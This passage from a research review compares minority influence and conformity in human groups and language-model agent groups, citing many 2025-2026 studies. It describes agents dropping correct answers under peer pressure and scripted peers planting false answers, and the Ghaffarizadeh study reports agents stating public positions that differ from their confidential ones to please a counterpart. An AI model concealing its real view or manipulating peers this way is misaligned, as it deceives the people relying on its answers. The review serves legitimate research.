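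Pitre and colleagues count a rescue when the initial majority is wrong, a minority is right, and the final answer is right. They count a suppression when a minority starts out right but the final answer is wrong. The first two percentages in the table are shares of all debates, including those where everyone agreed from the start. The last column, calculated from those two, is closer to a success rate for correct minorities.

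| Agents | Correct minority rescued | Correct minority suppressed | Rescues as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.87% | 11.37% | 41% |
| 5 | 4.11% | 14.67% | 22% |
| 7 | 2.50% | 17.70% | 12% |

Every figure in the last column would be 100% if truth always won, as the "truth wins" scheme assumes. In a group of three, a minority is a single agent, and it prevailed about two times in five. Lone correct students prevailed far more often on Trouche and colleagues' logic puzzle.

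Some of that gap comes from the types of questions. Rescues made up only 6% of the combined total on ethical judgements, where an agent can rarely prove its answer, compared with 43% on general knowledge and 45% on questions that require linking several facts. But they made up 27% on financial calculations, where an agent should be able to prove its answer. The 6% is slightly too low, because the count of suppressions on ethical judgements exceeds the number of debates in which a wrong majority stayed wrong, so it must also include some in which the initial majority was right.

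The decline from three agents to seven reflects more than group size. Pitre and colleagues enlarged the groups by adding different models, including stronger ones, so the questions that only a minority could answer may have been harder in groups of seven than in groups of three. A minority in a group of seven can also have two or three members, which makes its lower success more striking.

Most recoveries from a wrong start did not depend on a correct minority. Groups moved from a wrong majority to the right answer in 20.7% of debates, but only 5.8% of debates counted as rescues. In the other recoveries, the group apparently found the answer during the discussion or looked it up. On medical questions, where some groups could search textbooks, 56.2% of debates were recoveries and 0.4% were rescues. Researchers who use social decision schemes estimate the success of lone correct members from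 the improvement in group accuracy. Here, that method would greatly overestimate how often those members succeed.

A correct minority can lose because nobody listens or because its own members give up. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that agents often gave up correct answers in groups of three drawn from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, all now old models. An agent was most likely to do so when neither of the others shared its answer. Across the debates, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Promising the agents a payoff for each correct answer did not reliably reduce the changes from right to wrong, and in many cases increased them. Money had made Franzen and Mader's participants slightly more independent, but a payoff that exists only in a prompt is not the same incentive.

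### How often the dissenter deserves to win

Siding with the majority is not necessarily a mistake. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, June 2026) measured how often a lone dissenter is right. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debated 1,754 questions for two rounds, and 686 debates ended with two models against one. The dissenter was right in 175 of these (25.5%). In the other 511, either the majority was right or no model was.

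A listener who knew only the vote would therefore do well to follow the majority, but the advantage of doing so varied by subject. The dissenter was right in 14% of splits on questions about resolving an ambiguous pronoun and in 47% on commonsense questions, where knowing the vote was almost no help.

These dissenters are a selected group because He and colleagues counted the splits after the debate, which left out every dissenter who had already persuaded another model or given in. The 25.5% is a base rate for disagreements that survive discussion, and it doesn't measure how often a dissenter persuades anyone.

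Another part of the study comes closer to measuring persuasion. GPT-4o read the full record of each split debate and decided which side was right. It sided with the dissenter in 70 of the 175 cases where the dissenter was right (40%) and in 94 of the other 511 (18%). Correct dissenters were about twice as likely as the others to convince GPT-4o, but they were so outnumbered that its rulings lowered overall accuracy.

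Trouche and colleagues' first experiment is a rough human comparison. Students accepted a printed argument for the right answer 45% of the time, and none gave up a right answer for a wrong one. GPT-4o accepted good arguments about as often as the students did, but it was much worse at rejecting bad ones. The tasks were very different, and GPT-4o had not committed to an answer first, which probably made it easier to sway toward either right or wrong answers.

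A simple statistical program did better than GPT-4o. It sided with the dissenter only 48 times and was right in 39 of them. Its most useful inputs measured how much the other agents had agreed with each side's reasoning. He and colleagues chose the program's cut-off for each set of questions using the same data splits they scored it on, so it may be less accurate on new debates.

### Persistence and confidence

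Moscovici attributed a lone persuader's influence to consistency, and Nemeth and Wachtler to apparent confidence. In *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (May 2026), Bause, Niederle and colleagues studied which agents become influential in groups of five. They used GPT-5.4 Mini and two Qwen2.5 models, and gave some agents roles such as doctor or careless student.

They measured an agent's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers before the discussion:

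confidence = 1 − H ÷ log d

Here d is the number of options and H is the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. With four options, an agent that gives each 25% has a confidence of 0, and one that is certain has a confidence of 1. An agent that gives one option 90% and splits the rest evenly has a confidence of 0.69.

Bause and colleagues then fitted a version of the Friedkin-Johnsen formula to each discussion and defined an agent's influence as the weight of its starting view in the group's final view. Confidence was among the strongest predictors of influence, and an agent's confidence relative to its most confident rival mattered more than its absolute confidence. The most influential agents were also the most stubborn, meaning that they gave the most weight to their starting views.

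The formula by itself produces part of this apparent support for Moscovici. Suppose, with invented values, that one agent holds one answer and four hold another, that all listen to one another equally, and that each gives 10% weight to its starting view every round. The four eventually put 18% of their belief in the lone agent's answer. If only the lone agent's weight on its starting view rises to 50%, that figure becomes 53%. The increase occurs because the lone agent keeps influencing the others after they have started to give way, not because its arguments are better. An agent that gave no weight to its starting view would have no lasting influence in this formula.

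The predictions are also less impressive than they seem. A statistical model predicted with 90% accuracy whether an agent would become the most influential in its group, but in a group of five, always answering "no" would be correct 80% of the time.

Confidence and persistence are hard to separate in this study, because confident agents were more likely to keep their answers. The study also doesn't show that sounding confident helps. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, claiming absolute certainty made peers less persuasive. Perhaps an agent's certainty affects the others mainly by making the agent hold out longer and argue more specifically. A confident agent may also be right more often, although confidence is a poor guide to correctness in a debate. Pitre and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence rose by 10.5 points in debates that ended with a wrong answer and by 5.5 points in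 those that ended with a correct one.

### Length, expertise and track record

Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested other sources of influence in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*. They gave one target model the opinions of five peers, and had secretly instructed some of those peers to argue for a wrong answer. The target then decided alone, without discussion.

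A single wrong peer could lower a model's accuracy more by making a longer argument. Ko and colleagues tested this with questions about people in everyday situations, designed to detect social bias. When they lengthened the argument from one sentence to three paragraphs, the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B fell by 3 to 4 points. The larger Qwen2.5 14B lost about 10 points when the question contained enough facts to answer it, but hardly any when the right response was that nobody could tell.

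Ko and colleagues compare this with the human tendency to see talkative people as competent. However, three paragraphs can hold more arguments than one sentence, and Stasser's mock jurors responded to the number of arguments on each side. Padding a short argument without adding reasons would test whether length matters by itself.

In this study, "perceived expertise" means the size of the model that wrote the wrong arguments, which the target did not know. Three wrong peers using Qwen2.5 14B misled a 7B target more than three using Qwen2.5 7B did, but this may only mean that better models write better arguments. The study came closest to testing claimed expertise when it had the three wrong peers stress their experience and credentials. This style had no additional effect on the 7B target, but it lowered the 14B target's accuracy on a difficult test of academic knowledge.

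Batra and colleagues tested credentials more directly by adding a description to a single peer's argument. It presented the peer as either a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. The researchers divided the probability the target gave to the peer's answer by the probability it gave to its own. The table shows how much each change of description multiplied that ratio, converted from the logarithms they report.

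| Model | From member of the public to professor | From poor to strong record |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.1 times | 1.8 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 times | 2.4 times |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 2.2 times | 6.7 times |

The track record influenced all three models more than the title did, and a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. This ordering is sensible, and it suggests that a lone persuader would gain more from having been right before than from claiming authority.

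On Qwen, a peer's reasoning without its final answer multiplied the ratio by 3.7, compared with 1.8 for the answer alone. A dissenter who only restates its position, as Moscovici's scripted peers did, leaves out the more effective part of its message.

When Batra and colleagues relabelled a peer's argument as the target model's own earlier response, without changing a word, the odds in favour of that text rose by a factor of between 2.1 and 3.7. An agent that reads its own previous answer beside a dissenter's therefore starts with a bias towards its own, which makes it harder to persuade.

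### A dissenter who voices the model's own leaning

The most serious difficulty in interpreting these discussions is that copies of a model share its built-in leanings, so a dissenter that voices one of them can seem to win over agents that would have changed their answers anyway. The naming game had the same problem.

A group of copies of one language model can move towards a lone dissenter's answer without being persuaded. Suppose that the model, answering alone, chooses A 60% of the time and B 40%. When three copies split two to one, the lone member will hold A in 40% of cases by chance. If the copies then answer again and some of the majority return to A, the model's usual choice, the group moves towards the lone member. Batra and colleagues found that when groups split two to one became unanimous, they settled on the initial majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. The lone member's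 answer therefore prevailed in at most 17% to 27% of cases, and some of those may reflect chance rather than persuasion.

Leanings can also take a group beyond any view its members stated at the start. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (June 2026), Pokharel and Dantu had three copies of a model diagnose a disease from a list of symptoms. Each copy gave probabilities for its candidate diseases, then spent five rounds reading one neighbour's answer and reconsidering its own. In one run with Llama 3.1 70B, the probability of the correct disease rose from 60% to 93%, higher than any agent's initial estimate. If the agents had only averaged their views, they could not have moved outside the range of their initial estimates.

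Pokharel and Dantu therefore added a term for a hidden "anchor", a belief that keeps attracting the agent whatever its neighbour says:

x_i(k+1) = x_i(k) + α × [x_j(k) − x_i(k)] + β × [b_i − x_i(k)]

Here x_i(k) is the probability agent i gives to a disease after k rounds, x_j(k) is its neighbour's, and b_i is the anchor. α sets the strength of the neighbour's pull and β the strength of the anchor's. For Llama, β averaged 0.34. Suppose all three agents start at 60% and their anchor is at 95%, a value invented for the example. The agents agree, so the neighbour's pull is zero, but the anchor's pull still moves them to 91% after five rounds. If a fourth agent had argued for 95% throughout, an observer would credit it with persuading the other three.

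The evidence for anchors is limited. The probability of the correct disease rose more than 10 points above its starting range in 77% of runs with Llama, but in only 23% with Qwen3-32B and 27% with gpt-oss-20b. When Pokharel and Dantu used the fitted formula to predict new runs, the anchor clearly improved the predictions only for Llama. They inferred the anchors from the agents' answers and did not look for them inside the model. They also ran no version without a neighbour, so the rise might come from repeated asking, which can make a model state higher probabilities. None of their groups contained a designated dissenter, so it is only an inference that a dissenter could benefit from an anchor, though the results of the naming game also suggest it.

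The same problem affects Ersoz's most interesting result. In the run that ended in acquittal, at least half of the Llama jurors had chosen not guilty when nobody assigned them a vote. When the instruction to keep an open mind produced six vote changes per run, some jurors may have changed their votes without being persuaded by Juror 8. They may have been switching from an assigned vote to the one Llama would have reached from the evidence, or from its knowledge of how the film ends.

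Batra and colleagues ran a control that partly separates drift from persuasion. The same agents answered the same questions for the same number of rounds, but without seeing one another's messages. After twelve rounds, only about 36% of the groups that had started out divided were unanimous, compared with at least 94% when the agents could read one another's messages. Most of the agreement therefore came from communication. However, the control cannot isolate the effect of a lone persuader, because it also removes the messages that members of the majority send to each other.

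To do that, an experimenter would keep the discussion intact and replace only the persuader with an ordinary member of the majority. The persuader would also have to take each side in turn, as in the naming game. Batra and colleagues alternated the answers in their test of professors and track records, where one target read one peer's response, but not in their live groups.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that when the majority starts at B, 25% of it moves to A without a persuader and 40% does with one. When the majority starts at A, 2% moves to B without a persuader and 17% does with one. After subtracting the drift, each persuader moved 15% of the majority, even though the total share that switched was more than twice as large for the one who argued for A.

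## Whether a changed answer is a changed view, 2026

When a model switches answers after hearing its peers, it may have changed its view (conversion) or only its stated answer (compliance). Conversion theory links compliance to majorities and conversion to persistent minorities, though experiments on people only partly support it. To test this on models, researchers need to measure a model's view separately from the answer it gives the group. Some ask the model again where its peers can't see the reply, and others examine its internal activity as it answers.

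### An unstated fact inside the model

In *Silent Dissent* (October 2026), Ni and Zou first searched the target's internal activity for the multiple-choice letter it had originally preferred. To check the method, they had a coordinator order the target to report a particular letter whatever it thought. The target's own letter should still have been detectable, but the method ranked it first in 0 of 1,000 cases. They therefore looked for something that the target never has to say.

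Their new questions take two steps. To name the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Familia, a model has to identify the country as Spain and then its capital as Madrid. Neither the question nor the answer mentions Spain. If the target answers "Rome" while Spain is still active inside it, the target is still carrying out the first step toward the correct answer.

In each trial, the target first completed the statement alone. Ni and Zou used only the 3% to 9% of facts in the main collection that the model knew, and kept the items it answered correctly. Three scripted peers then gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, which was the right answer to a different question. A moderator asked the target to complete the statement again, and Ni and Zou read its internal activity just before its second answer began.

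A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer passes a list of numbers to the next, and the last layer's numbers determine the next word. A "lens" translates an earlier layer's numbers into words too. Ni and Zou mainly used one called the Jacobian lens:

word scores = W × norm(J × h)

Here h is the activity at the chosen layer, and J is the average effect of a change in h on the last layer. The function norm rescales the result, and W turns it into a score for every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and so treats the earlier layer as the last.

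Ni and Zou counted the layers in which the middle fact ranked among the top 100 of the model's 128,000 or more words and fragments. They subtracted the same count for an unrelated middle fact, then divided by the number of layers they read. To use invented counts, if Spain ranked in the top 100 in six of eight layers and an unrelated country did in one, the score would be (6 − 1) ÷ 8, or about 0.63. The table shows the average score for targets that gave in, first with their own earlier answer visible and then with it hidden.

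| Model | Gave in, own answer visible | Score | Gave in, own answer hidden | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

With their own answer visible, targets that gave in still represented the original middle fact in three of the four models, but barely in Llama. The representation was weaker than when peers agreed, so giving in changed more than the stated answer. On the same items, the score after giving in, as a share of the score with agreeing peers, was 89% in Qwen3.5-4B, 52% in Qwen3.6-27B, 28% in Gemma and 6% in Llama.

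The trace is also fainter than readers may infer from the scores. When Ni and Zou counted only the top ten words instead of the top 100, the score fell to 0.12 in Qwen3.5-4B and to zero in the other models. The Madrid example illustrates the method better than the results, because three of the four models never gave in on a capital city. Most of the evidence comes from questions about birthplaces and universities.

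### What hiding the earlier answer revealed

A target that can see its earlier answer, "Madrid", might get Spain from that word rather than from the question. To rule this out, Ni and Zou replaced the earlier answer with "(answer submitted)". With this change, targets that gave in represented the original middle fact in all four models, including Llama. They did so even when Ni and Zou removed the first round, so that the target first answered after seeing its peers' responses.

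The models can therefore work out the middle fact from the question while stating the majority's answer. But targets that had never given an answer also represented the middle fact, which weakens the case that it is left over from an earlier view. A model may process the question as usual and then take its answer from its peers. Ni and Zou say that representing a premise is not the same as believing it.

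A low score is even harder to interpret. When a coordinator ordered targets to give a particular answer, the score fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.04 or less in the other models, although nobody had tried to persuade them. Llama's low score therefore doesn't show that its original view was gone.

Ni and Zou also tested whether the middle fact could still affect the answer. They pushed the internal activity of targets that had given in towards the original middle fact. This brought back the original answer in 41% of cases in Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 8% when they pushed towards an unrelated middle fact. The figures for Qwen3.6-27B were 19% and 9%. The push had no effect in Gemma or Llama. These figures somewhat overstate the effect, because Ni and Zou chose the strength of push that worked best after seeing the results.

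Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 89% of questions when it couldn't see its earlier answer, compared with 8% when it could, so most of its apparent independence depended on seeing that answer. Hiding the earlier answer also made Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma give in more often, but Llama gave in less. A persuader's success may therefore depend heavily on whether the software shows agents their previous answers.

### Private views written into the prompt

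Asking models privately is simpler, but the prompt can supply both the private view and the pressure to hide it. In August 2026, *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* reported on groups of 20 agents discussing a policy, such as a compulsory return to the office. The prompts gave 16 agents a private objection and the other four a reason to support the policy. The eight models tested included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.7. On average, about 85% of the objectors said only supportive or neutral things in the discussion.

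Much of this result comes from the design. The agents objected in private because the prompt had told them to. The study measured their private views only before the discussion, so it cannot show that they still held those views afterward. The prompt also told objectors that most people seemed to support the policy, and it gave them the goal "Share your thoughts while fitting in."

When the study removed both the goal and the statement about other people's support, the average fell from 85% to 72%. Llama 3.3 70B dropped from 92% to 52%, while Kimi-K2.7 hardly changed and DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 79% to 89%. The instruction to fit in therefore does not fully explain the results. But the shorter prompt still described who had endorsed the policy. The scoring also still counted neutral statements as conformity, so an agent that avoided the subject would score the same as one that praised the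 policy.

The study then had one participant voice serious concerns and ask whether anyone else shared them. It counted the dissent as successful when open opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points. This happened in 48% of GPT-4o's discussions, 26% of Qwen3 235B's, 6% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and none of Kimi-K2.7's. In another version, the dissenter claimed to have spoken privately with several people who agreed, and the success rate rose from 48% to 64% for GPT-4o and from 9% to 47% for Llama. Announcing an anonymous poll in which 80% opposed the policy worked less well for both models.

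Most of the group already had a private objection, so this dissenter was not a lone persuader in the usual sense. Any success came from getting agents to voice views the prompt had assigned them. Llama's response suggests that a dissenter who can point to supporters has an advantage, even if nobody else has heard from those supporters.

*Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2025) studied the related theory that people with unpopular views stop expressing them for fear of isolation. One hundred agents rated a film in turn, each seeing the average of the earlier ratings. When the agents also had different personalities, an early lead for one side tended to grow until the ratings converged. Without assigned personalities, the early ratings fixed the outcome almost at once. GPT-4o mini and Mistral-8B-Instruct both behaved this way. But every agent had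 to give a rating and none gave a private one, so the results don't show whether an agent hid its opinion or changed it.

The distinction affects whether a correct minority can recover. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, compared the public and private answers of nine models. They also derived a limit on how often agents can state the majority's answer against their own view before a small correct minority dies out:

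c* = γ ÷ (γ + a)

Here a is the share of these public concessions in which the agent's private answer also changes to the majority's, and γ is the net rate at which agents correct themselves after seeing dissent. If a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, the minority can grow only if agents hide their disagreement less than about 55% of the time. If agents never changed their private answers when they conceded publicly, a would be zero and the limit would rise to 100%.

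When Mansuri and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning, private answers followed public ones less often, and groups gained more from discussion. With reasoning on, the majority changed private answers as well as public ones. The simplest version of conversion theory says that majorities obtain only compliance, so this is evidence against applying that version to models.

### One persuader and nine private answers

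Ni and Zou's internal evidence mostly concerns targets that yield to a unanimous majority. They also tested a single scripted peer, which changed the target's answer 0% to 10% of the time, but that peer faced only the target, not a group. When they let three copies of a model debate freely, they found the middle fact in 29 Llama agents that had adopted a peer's wrong answer. Some of these agents may have yielded to one peer and others to two, but Ni and Zou analyzed them together.

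The closest test of a lone persuader uses private answers instead. In *Believed but Not Said* (October 2026), Huang, Zou and colleagues had ten agents discuss a factual question for 16 rounds. One agent argued throughout for a false answer, for example that Muriel Spark wrote *The Kraken Wakes*, which is by John Wyndham. After every round, the researchers asked each of the others the question in a separate call that no other agent could see. They used 143 questions and six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Mistral Small 3.2 and gpt-oss-120B.

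Without a persuader, 0.6% of the agents privately gave the false answer at the end. With one persuader in a group of ten, 44.8% of the other agents did, and with three, 60.5% did. The models' own leanings can't explain this, because the researchers kept only questions on which the models very rarely gave the false answer without discussion.

Some of the agents had not known the right answer. In a smaller set of questions, 33% of those that had known it ended with the false one. Being in a group gave agents little protection overall. On the same questions, the persuader won over 39.3% of the others in groups of ten and 45.6% of agents that faced it alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. The effect varied by model. gpt-oss-120B ended with the false answer less often in a group (46%) than alone (83%), but Gemini did so more often in a group (71%) than alone (47%).

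Huang and colleagues compare public and private influence only for groups with three persuaders. Once the persuaders began speaking, the other agents privately gave the false answer in 51.6% of turns but publicly endorsed it in only 19.7%. This resembles the greater private than public influence Moscovici predicted for minorities. However, his participants had to name a colour aloud, while these agents could change the subject or ask a question. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that their automated judge may have missed implicit endorsements.

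The private question also asked agents to use their knowledge "and what was discussed", so an agent could have been reporting the discussion rather than its own view. Huang and colleagues therefore asked some of the agents that had faced three persuaders again, this time for what they themselves believed. The share giving the false answer fell only from 58.8% to 53.1%. By this measure, most of the changed answers were more than reports of the discussion.

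In other experiments, models have done the reverse, conceding in public and disagreeing in private. In Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues' *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026), two agents with different roles debated a decision, and the prompt gave one a reason to please the other, such as a grant application that depended on the other agent. When it had such a reason, the agent's public and confidential positions differed in about 40% of turns, compared with about 3% without one. The 40% figure varied by model, from about 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 to over 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

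Agents complied with a single counterpart in Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues' study, while three persuaders in a group of ten produced mainly private change in Huang and colleagues' study. The prompts probably explain this difference better than the number of opponents does. The first study's prompts gave agents a reason to avoid disagreeing, while the second's gave them no reason to please the persuaders.

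### Delayed and indirect change in models

No study yet appears to have tested whether a lone dissenter changes a model's answers later or on related questions. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the persuader never leaves, and the private question is always the one under discussion.

The nearest hint is Berjawi and colleagues' finding that, in political discussions among Llama 3.2 agents, the free agents' justifications came to resemble the fixed minority's more than their opinions did. That could be an early sign of indirect influence, but the agents may just have copied phrases they had read, as Moscovici's participants may have picked up the word "green".

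Delay also means something different for an ordinary chat model, which keeps only the text of a discussion that the software passes on. If an experimenter deletes the whole conversation, any change will disappear, however convincing the persuader was. A fairer test would delete only the persuader's messages and keep what the others wrote afterwards.

It is easier to test the agent with related questions. A researcher could ask an agent that now attributes *The Kraken Wakes* to Muriel Spark whether the same author wrote *The Day of the Triffids*. John Wyndham wrote both books. If the agent says yes, it has probably adopted the persuader's answer without connecting it to what else it knows.

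### People and a dissenting chatbot

*Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports the closest recent experiment on people, with language models as the peers. Each of 127 participants discussed one factual question, such as whether koalas are bears, and one question of values with three GPT-4o agents. In the majority condition, all three agents opposed the participant. In the minority condition, one opposed the participant and two agreed. In a third condition, two agents first agreed with the participant, then changed sides one after the other.

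Participants marked their opinion on a scale from −50 to +50 before the discussion and after each of its four rounds. The table shows the results for factual statements. The first two columns are averages over the four rounds, calculated from Lee and Lee's fitted model.

| Condition | Distance from starting opinion | Net movement against starting opinion | Changed sides at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
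| Three opponents | 31 points | 12 points | 46% |
| One opponent, two supporters | 24 points | 13 points | 26% |
| One opponent, joined by the others | 18 points | 3 points | 37% |

People moved farthest when all three agents opposed them, but many moved away from the agents' position. Net movement towards the opposing side was about as large with one opponent as with three. The differences in net movement and in how many people changed sides were not statistically reliable. Every group had at least one opponent, so some of the movement may have occurred anyway. On questions of values, people moved about 11 points in every condition.

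Afterwards, participants rated how far their real beliefs had changed. The average was between 4.6 and 4.7 in all three conditions, so participants reported no more change with a lone dissenter than with a majority. Their reports of answering against their true beliefs did not differ significantly between conditions either.

Lee and Lee nevertheless see signs of something like conversion in the minority condition, partly because some participants wrote that the dissenter had made them recheck their reasoning. On factual statements, 14 of the 43 people in that condition moved consistently against their starting opinion, compared with 10 of 41 who faced a majority. This small difference is weak evidence of conversion. Self-reports are also a poor test, because people may not notice their own conversion. The session lasted about half an hour and had no follow-up, so it could not show whether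 the dissenter's influence lasted or grew after the discussion.

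## The same discussion with people and with models, 2026

Most claims that language models conform more or less than people compare models on one task with people on another, so any difference could come from the task. Soffer and colleagues, for example, compared models with Asch's students in this way. In a matched comparison, people and models answer the same question and are scored in the same way. Ideally, they also start from the same answers.

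Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives people and models the same scripted lone persuader on the same task. The nearest evidence comes from studies that replay real group discussions with language models in place of the participants.

### One hundred groups and four cards

*DeliData* (2021) introduced a public collection of 500 group chats about the Wason card task. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the group must decide which cards to turn over to test a rule. Suppose the four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that every card with a vowel has an even number on the other side. According to *The effect of diversity on group decision-making* (2024), the tempting answer is A and 4, the vowel and the even number. The right answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could.

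Participants answered alone, then discussed the cards in a text chat and could submit new answers. *What makes you change your mind?* (2022) reports that 64% of the groups did better after the discussion.

In September 2026, Shao replayed 100 of these groups with agents running DeepSeek-V4-Flash (*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*). Each agent stood in for one participant. Shao gave it the cards, the rule and that person's first answer, told it to defend the answer, and reminded it of the answer on every turn. On its own, the model solves the task far more often than people do, so without assigned answers it would have brought its own solution into the discussion. Shao ran each group three times in the model's chat mode and three times in its reasoning mode, and scored agents and people with the same code.

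Shao counted a group as in full agreement when every member ended with the same cards, right or wrong. How often people reached full agreement depends on whether the count includes the roughly one-fifth of participants who never posted a message.

| Whose answers count | Human groups | Full agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's last recorded answer, including silent members' | 100 | 24.0% |
| Only answers that members actually submitted | 98 | 52.0% |
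| Only members who posted a message | 100 | 57.0% |
| Everyone's, but only in groups where everyone posted | 45 | 51.1% |

In the 45 groups where everyone posted, people agreed fully 51.1% of the time, compared with 85.2% for agents in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results, which would normally be a reason for doubt, but the planned comparison of all 100 groups produced larger gaps (62 and 72 percentage points), partly because silent people lowered the human figure. Counting only submitted answers gave gaps of 34.0 and 43.9 points, almost the same as in the 45 groups.

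Some of the remaining gap may come from measurement. Shao asked every agent for a final answer, whereas the human data show each person's last selection. Someone who came to agree with the group but never updated their selection would count as disagreeing.

### Agreement with and without peers

Shao then changed the procedure to find out where the agreement came from. In one version, the agents had the same number of turns but could not see one another's messages. In another, Shao kept the logic of the rule but replaced the letters and numbers with the words "maple", "birch", "lantern" and "candle", so that the model could not simply recall the well-known answer. The table gives the share of all groups that agreed on a right or a wrong answer. The human row includes silent members.

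| Version | Chat, right | Chat, wrong | Reasoning, right | Reasoning, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 54.0% | 32.0% | 84.0% | 12.0% |
| Fixed length, peers visible | 55.0% | 32.0% | 88.3% | 11.7% |
| Fixed length, peers hidden | 26.3% | 4.7% | 91.0% | 0% |
| Disguised cards | 36.7% | 43.3% | 24.7% | 74.0% |
| People, original cards | 11.0% | 13.0% | – | – |

In chat mode, seeing peers' messages raised the share of groups in full agreement from 31% to 87%. Agreement on right answers rose by 29 points and agreement on wrong answers by 27, so the agents influenced one another a great deal but were not much good at telling right arguments from wrong ones. In reasoning mode, 91% of groups agreed on the right cards without reading their peers' messages. Discussion brought the remaining groups into agreement but also led some to a wrong answer.

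With disguised cards, 74% of the reasoning groups agreed on a wrong answer. Shao did not run the disguised cards with peers hidden, so it is unclear whether peer pressure caused this or the agents all made the same mistake independently. The reworded rule was also less natural than the original.

The choice of model and the stopping point don't explain the high agreement either. Disabling the rule that ended a discussion once everyone agreed made hardly any difference. Agents running Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from another developer, agreed fully in 65.7% of groups, less often than the DeepSeek agents but far more often than people, who did so in 24.0% of groups by the same measure.

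### What became of minority views

All but one of the 45 groups disagreed at the start, with an average of 2.7 different answers among 3.2 people. At the end, at least one member still disagreed in about 49% of the human groups, compared with 15% of the model groups in chat mode and 4% in reasoning mode.

Shao also measured how concentrated the final answers were by squaring each answer's share of the group and adding the squares. A unanimous group scores 1, and a group of four with one holdout scores 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. Across all 100 groups, people averaged 0.62 and the chat agents 0.94. Silent members lower the human score, so the 0.62 average does not mean that the typical group had one active holdout. Still, a researcher who used these agents to predict whether a dissenter would hold out would usually conclude, wrongly, that the disagreement would disappear.

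A unanimous group may have adopted its dissenter's answer or one that nobody held at first, so unanimity alone does not show that the majority won. In reasoning mode, 84% of groups agreed on the right cards, but only 33% of groups included a member who had been assigned those cards. So at least half of the groups settled on an answer that no member had started with. By the same calculation, at least a fifth of groups did so in chat mode.

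The agents often gave up their assigned answers for the model's own. Only 34.6% kept the assigned answer throughout in chat mode, and 17.1% in reasoning mode. Telling the agents to defend an answer helped somewhat, since chat groups without that instruction reached full agreement 98.7% of the time. Repeating the assigned answer on every turn did not help further.

This makes assigned answers a poor test of persuasion. A persuader arguing for A and 7 would have appeared to persuade nearly every reasoning group, even if its members could not read the messages.

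### One correct member against the rest

Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026), in *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, came closer to a matched test of a lone persuader. They compared the same human chats with discussions among groups of three agents, using slightly modified versions of the cards. The agents ran on Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters or on gpt-oss-20b. These models are all open-weight and much less capable than the best models of late 2026. The agents started from their own answers rather than the participants'.

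For groups in which exactly one member began with the right answer, Tak and colleagues report how often the group's final average fell below that member's starting score. That score was perfect, so the average fell below it whenever anyone ended with a mistake. In the remaining groups, everyone ended up right.

| The other members' first answers | People: everyone ended right | Models: everyone ended right |
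|---|---|---|
| The same wrong answer | 47.5% of 40 groups | 53.9% of 856 groups |
| Two different wrong answers | 21.4% of 56 groups | 49.1% of 631 groups |

Against a united majority, a lone correct member did about equally well among people and models. With only 40 human groups, a true difference of 10 points either way would be easy to miss. When the others disagreed among themselves, the lone correct member did much better among models than among people. The weaker result among people is surprising, since a divided majority should be easier to win over. Perhaps the people in those groups were more confused about the task.

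These percentages reflect more than persuasion. A model that starts with a wrong answer may correct itself on a second try, and Tak and colleagues ran no version without peers to show how often that happens. The human groups also varied in size, and silent members with wrong answers may have lowered the groups' success. On Trouche and colleagues' logic puzzle, lone correct students won over their groups every time, so the rate for people also depends heavily on the task and setting.

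The discussions differed more clearly. Models moved towards their peers' current answers more strongly than people did, and settled on an answer sooner. When only one member had chosen a card at first, human groups almost always mentioned it, but model groups often didn't. A correct minority among the models succeeded mainly when it repeated its answer early and kept it to the end.

Some models abandoned right answers more often than people did. Of the people who started with the right answer, 19.6% ended with a wrong one. In groups of copies of a single model, the figure was 78.7% for Qwen3-4B, 51.1% for Qwen3-32B and 12.2% for gpt-oss-20b. The gap between the highest and lowest models is larger than the gap between any model and people, so a single figure for "language models" would mean little here.

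### When each member knows something different

A lone dissenter may also be the only member who knows an important fact. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gave groups of people and groups of GPT-4.1 agents the same three problems of this kind. In one, four members choose where to evacuate. The facts they all know count against the right destination, North Hill. Only one member knows that a dam is about to release water, and only one other knows that the river is already just below the bridge to West City.

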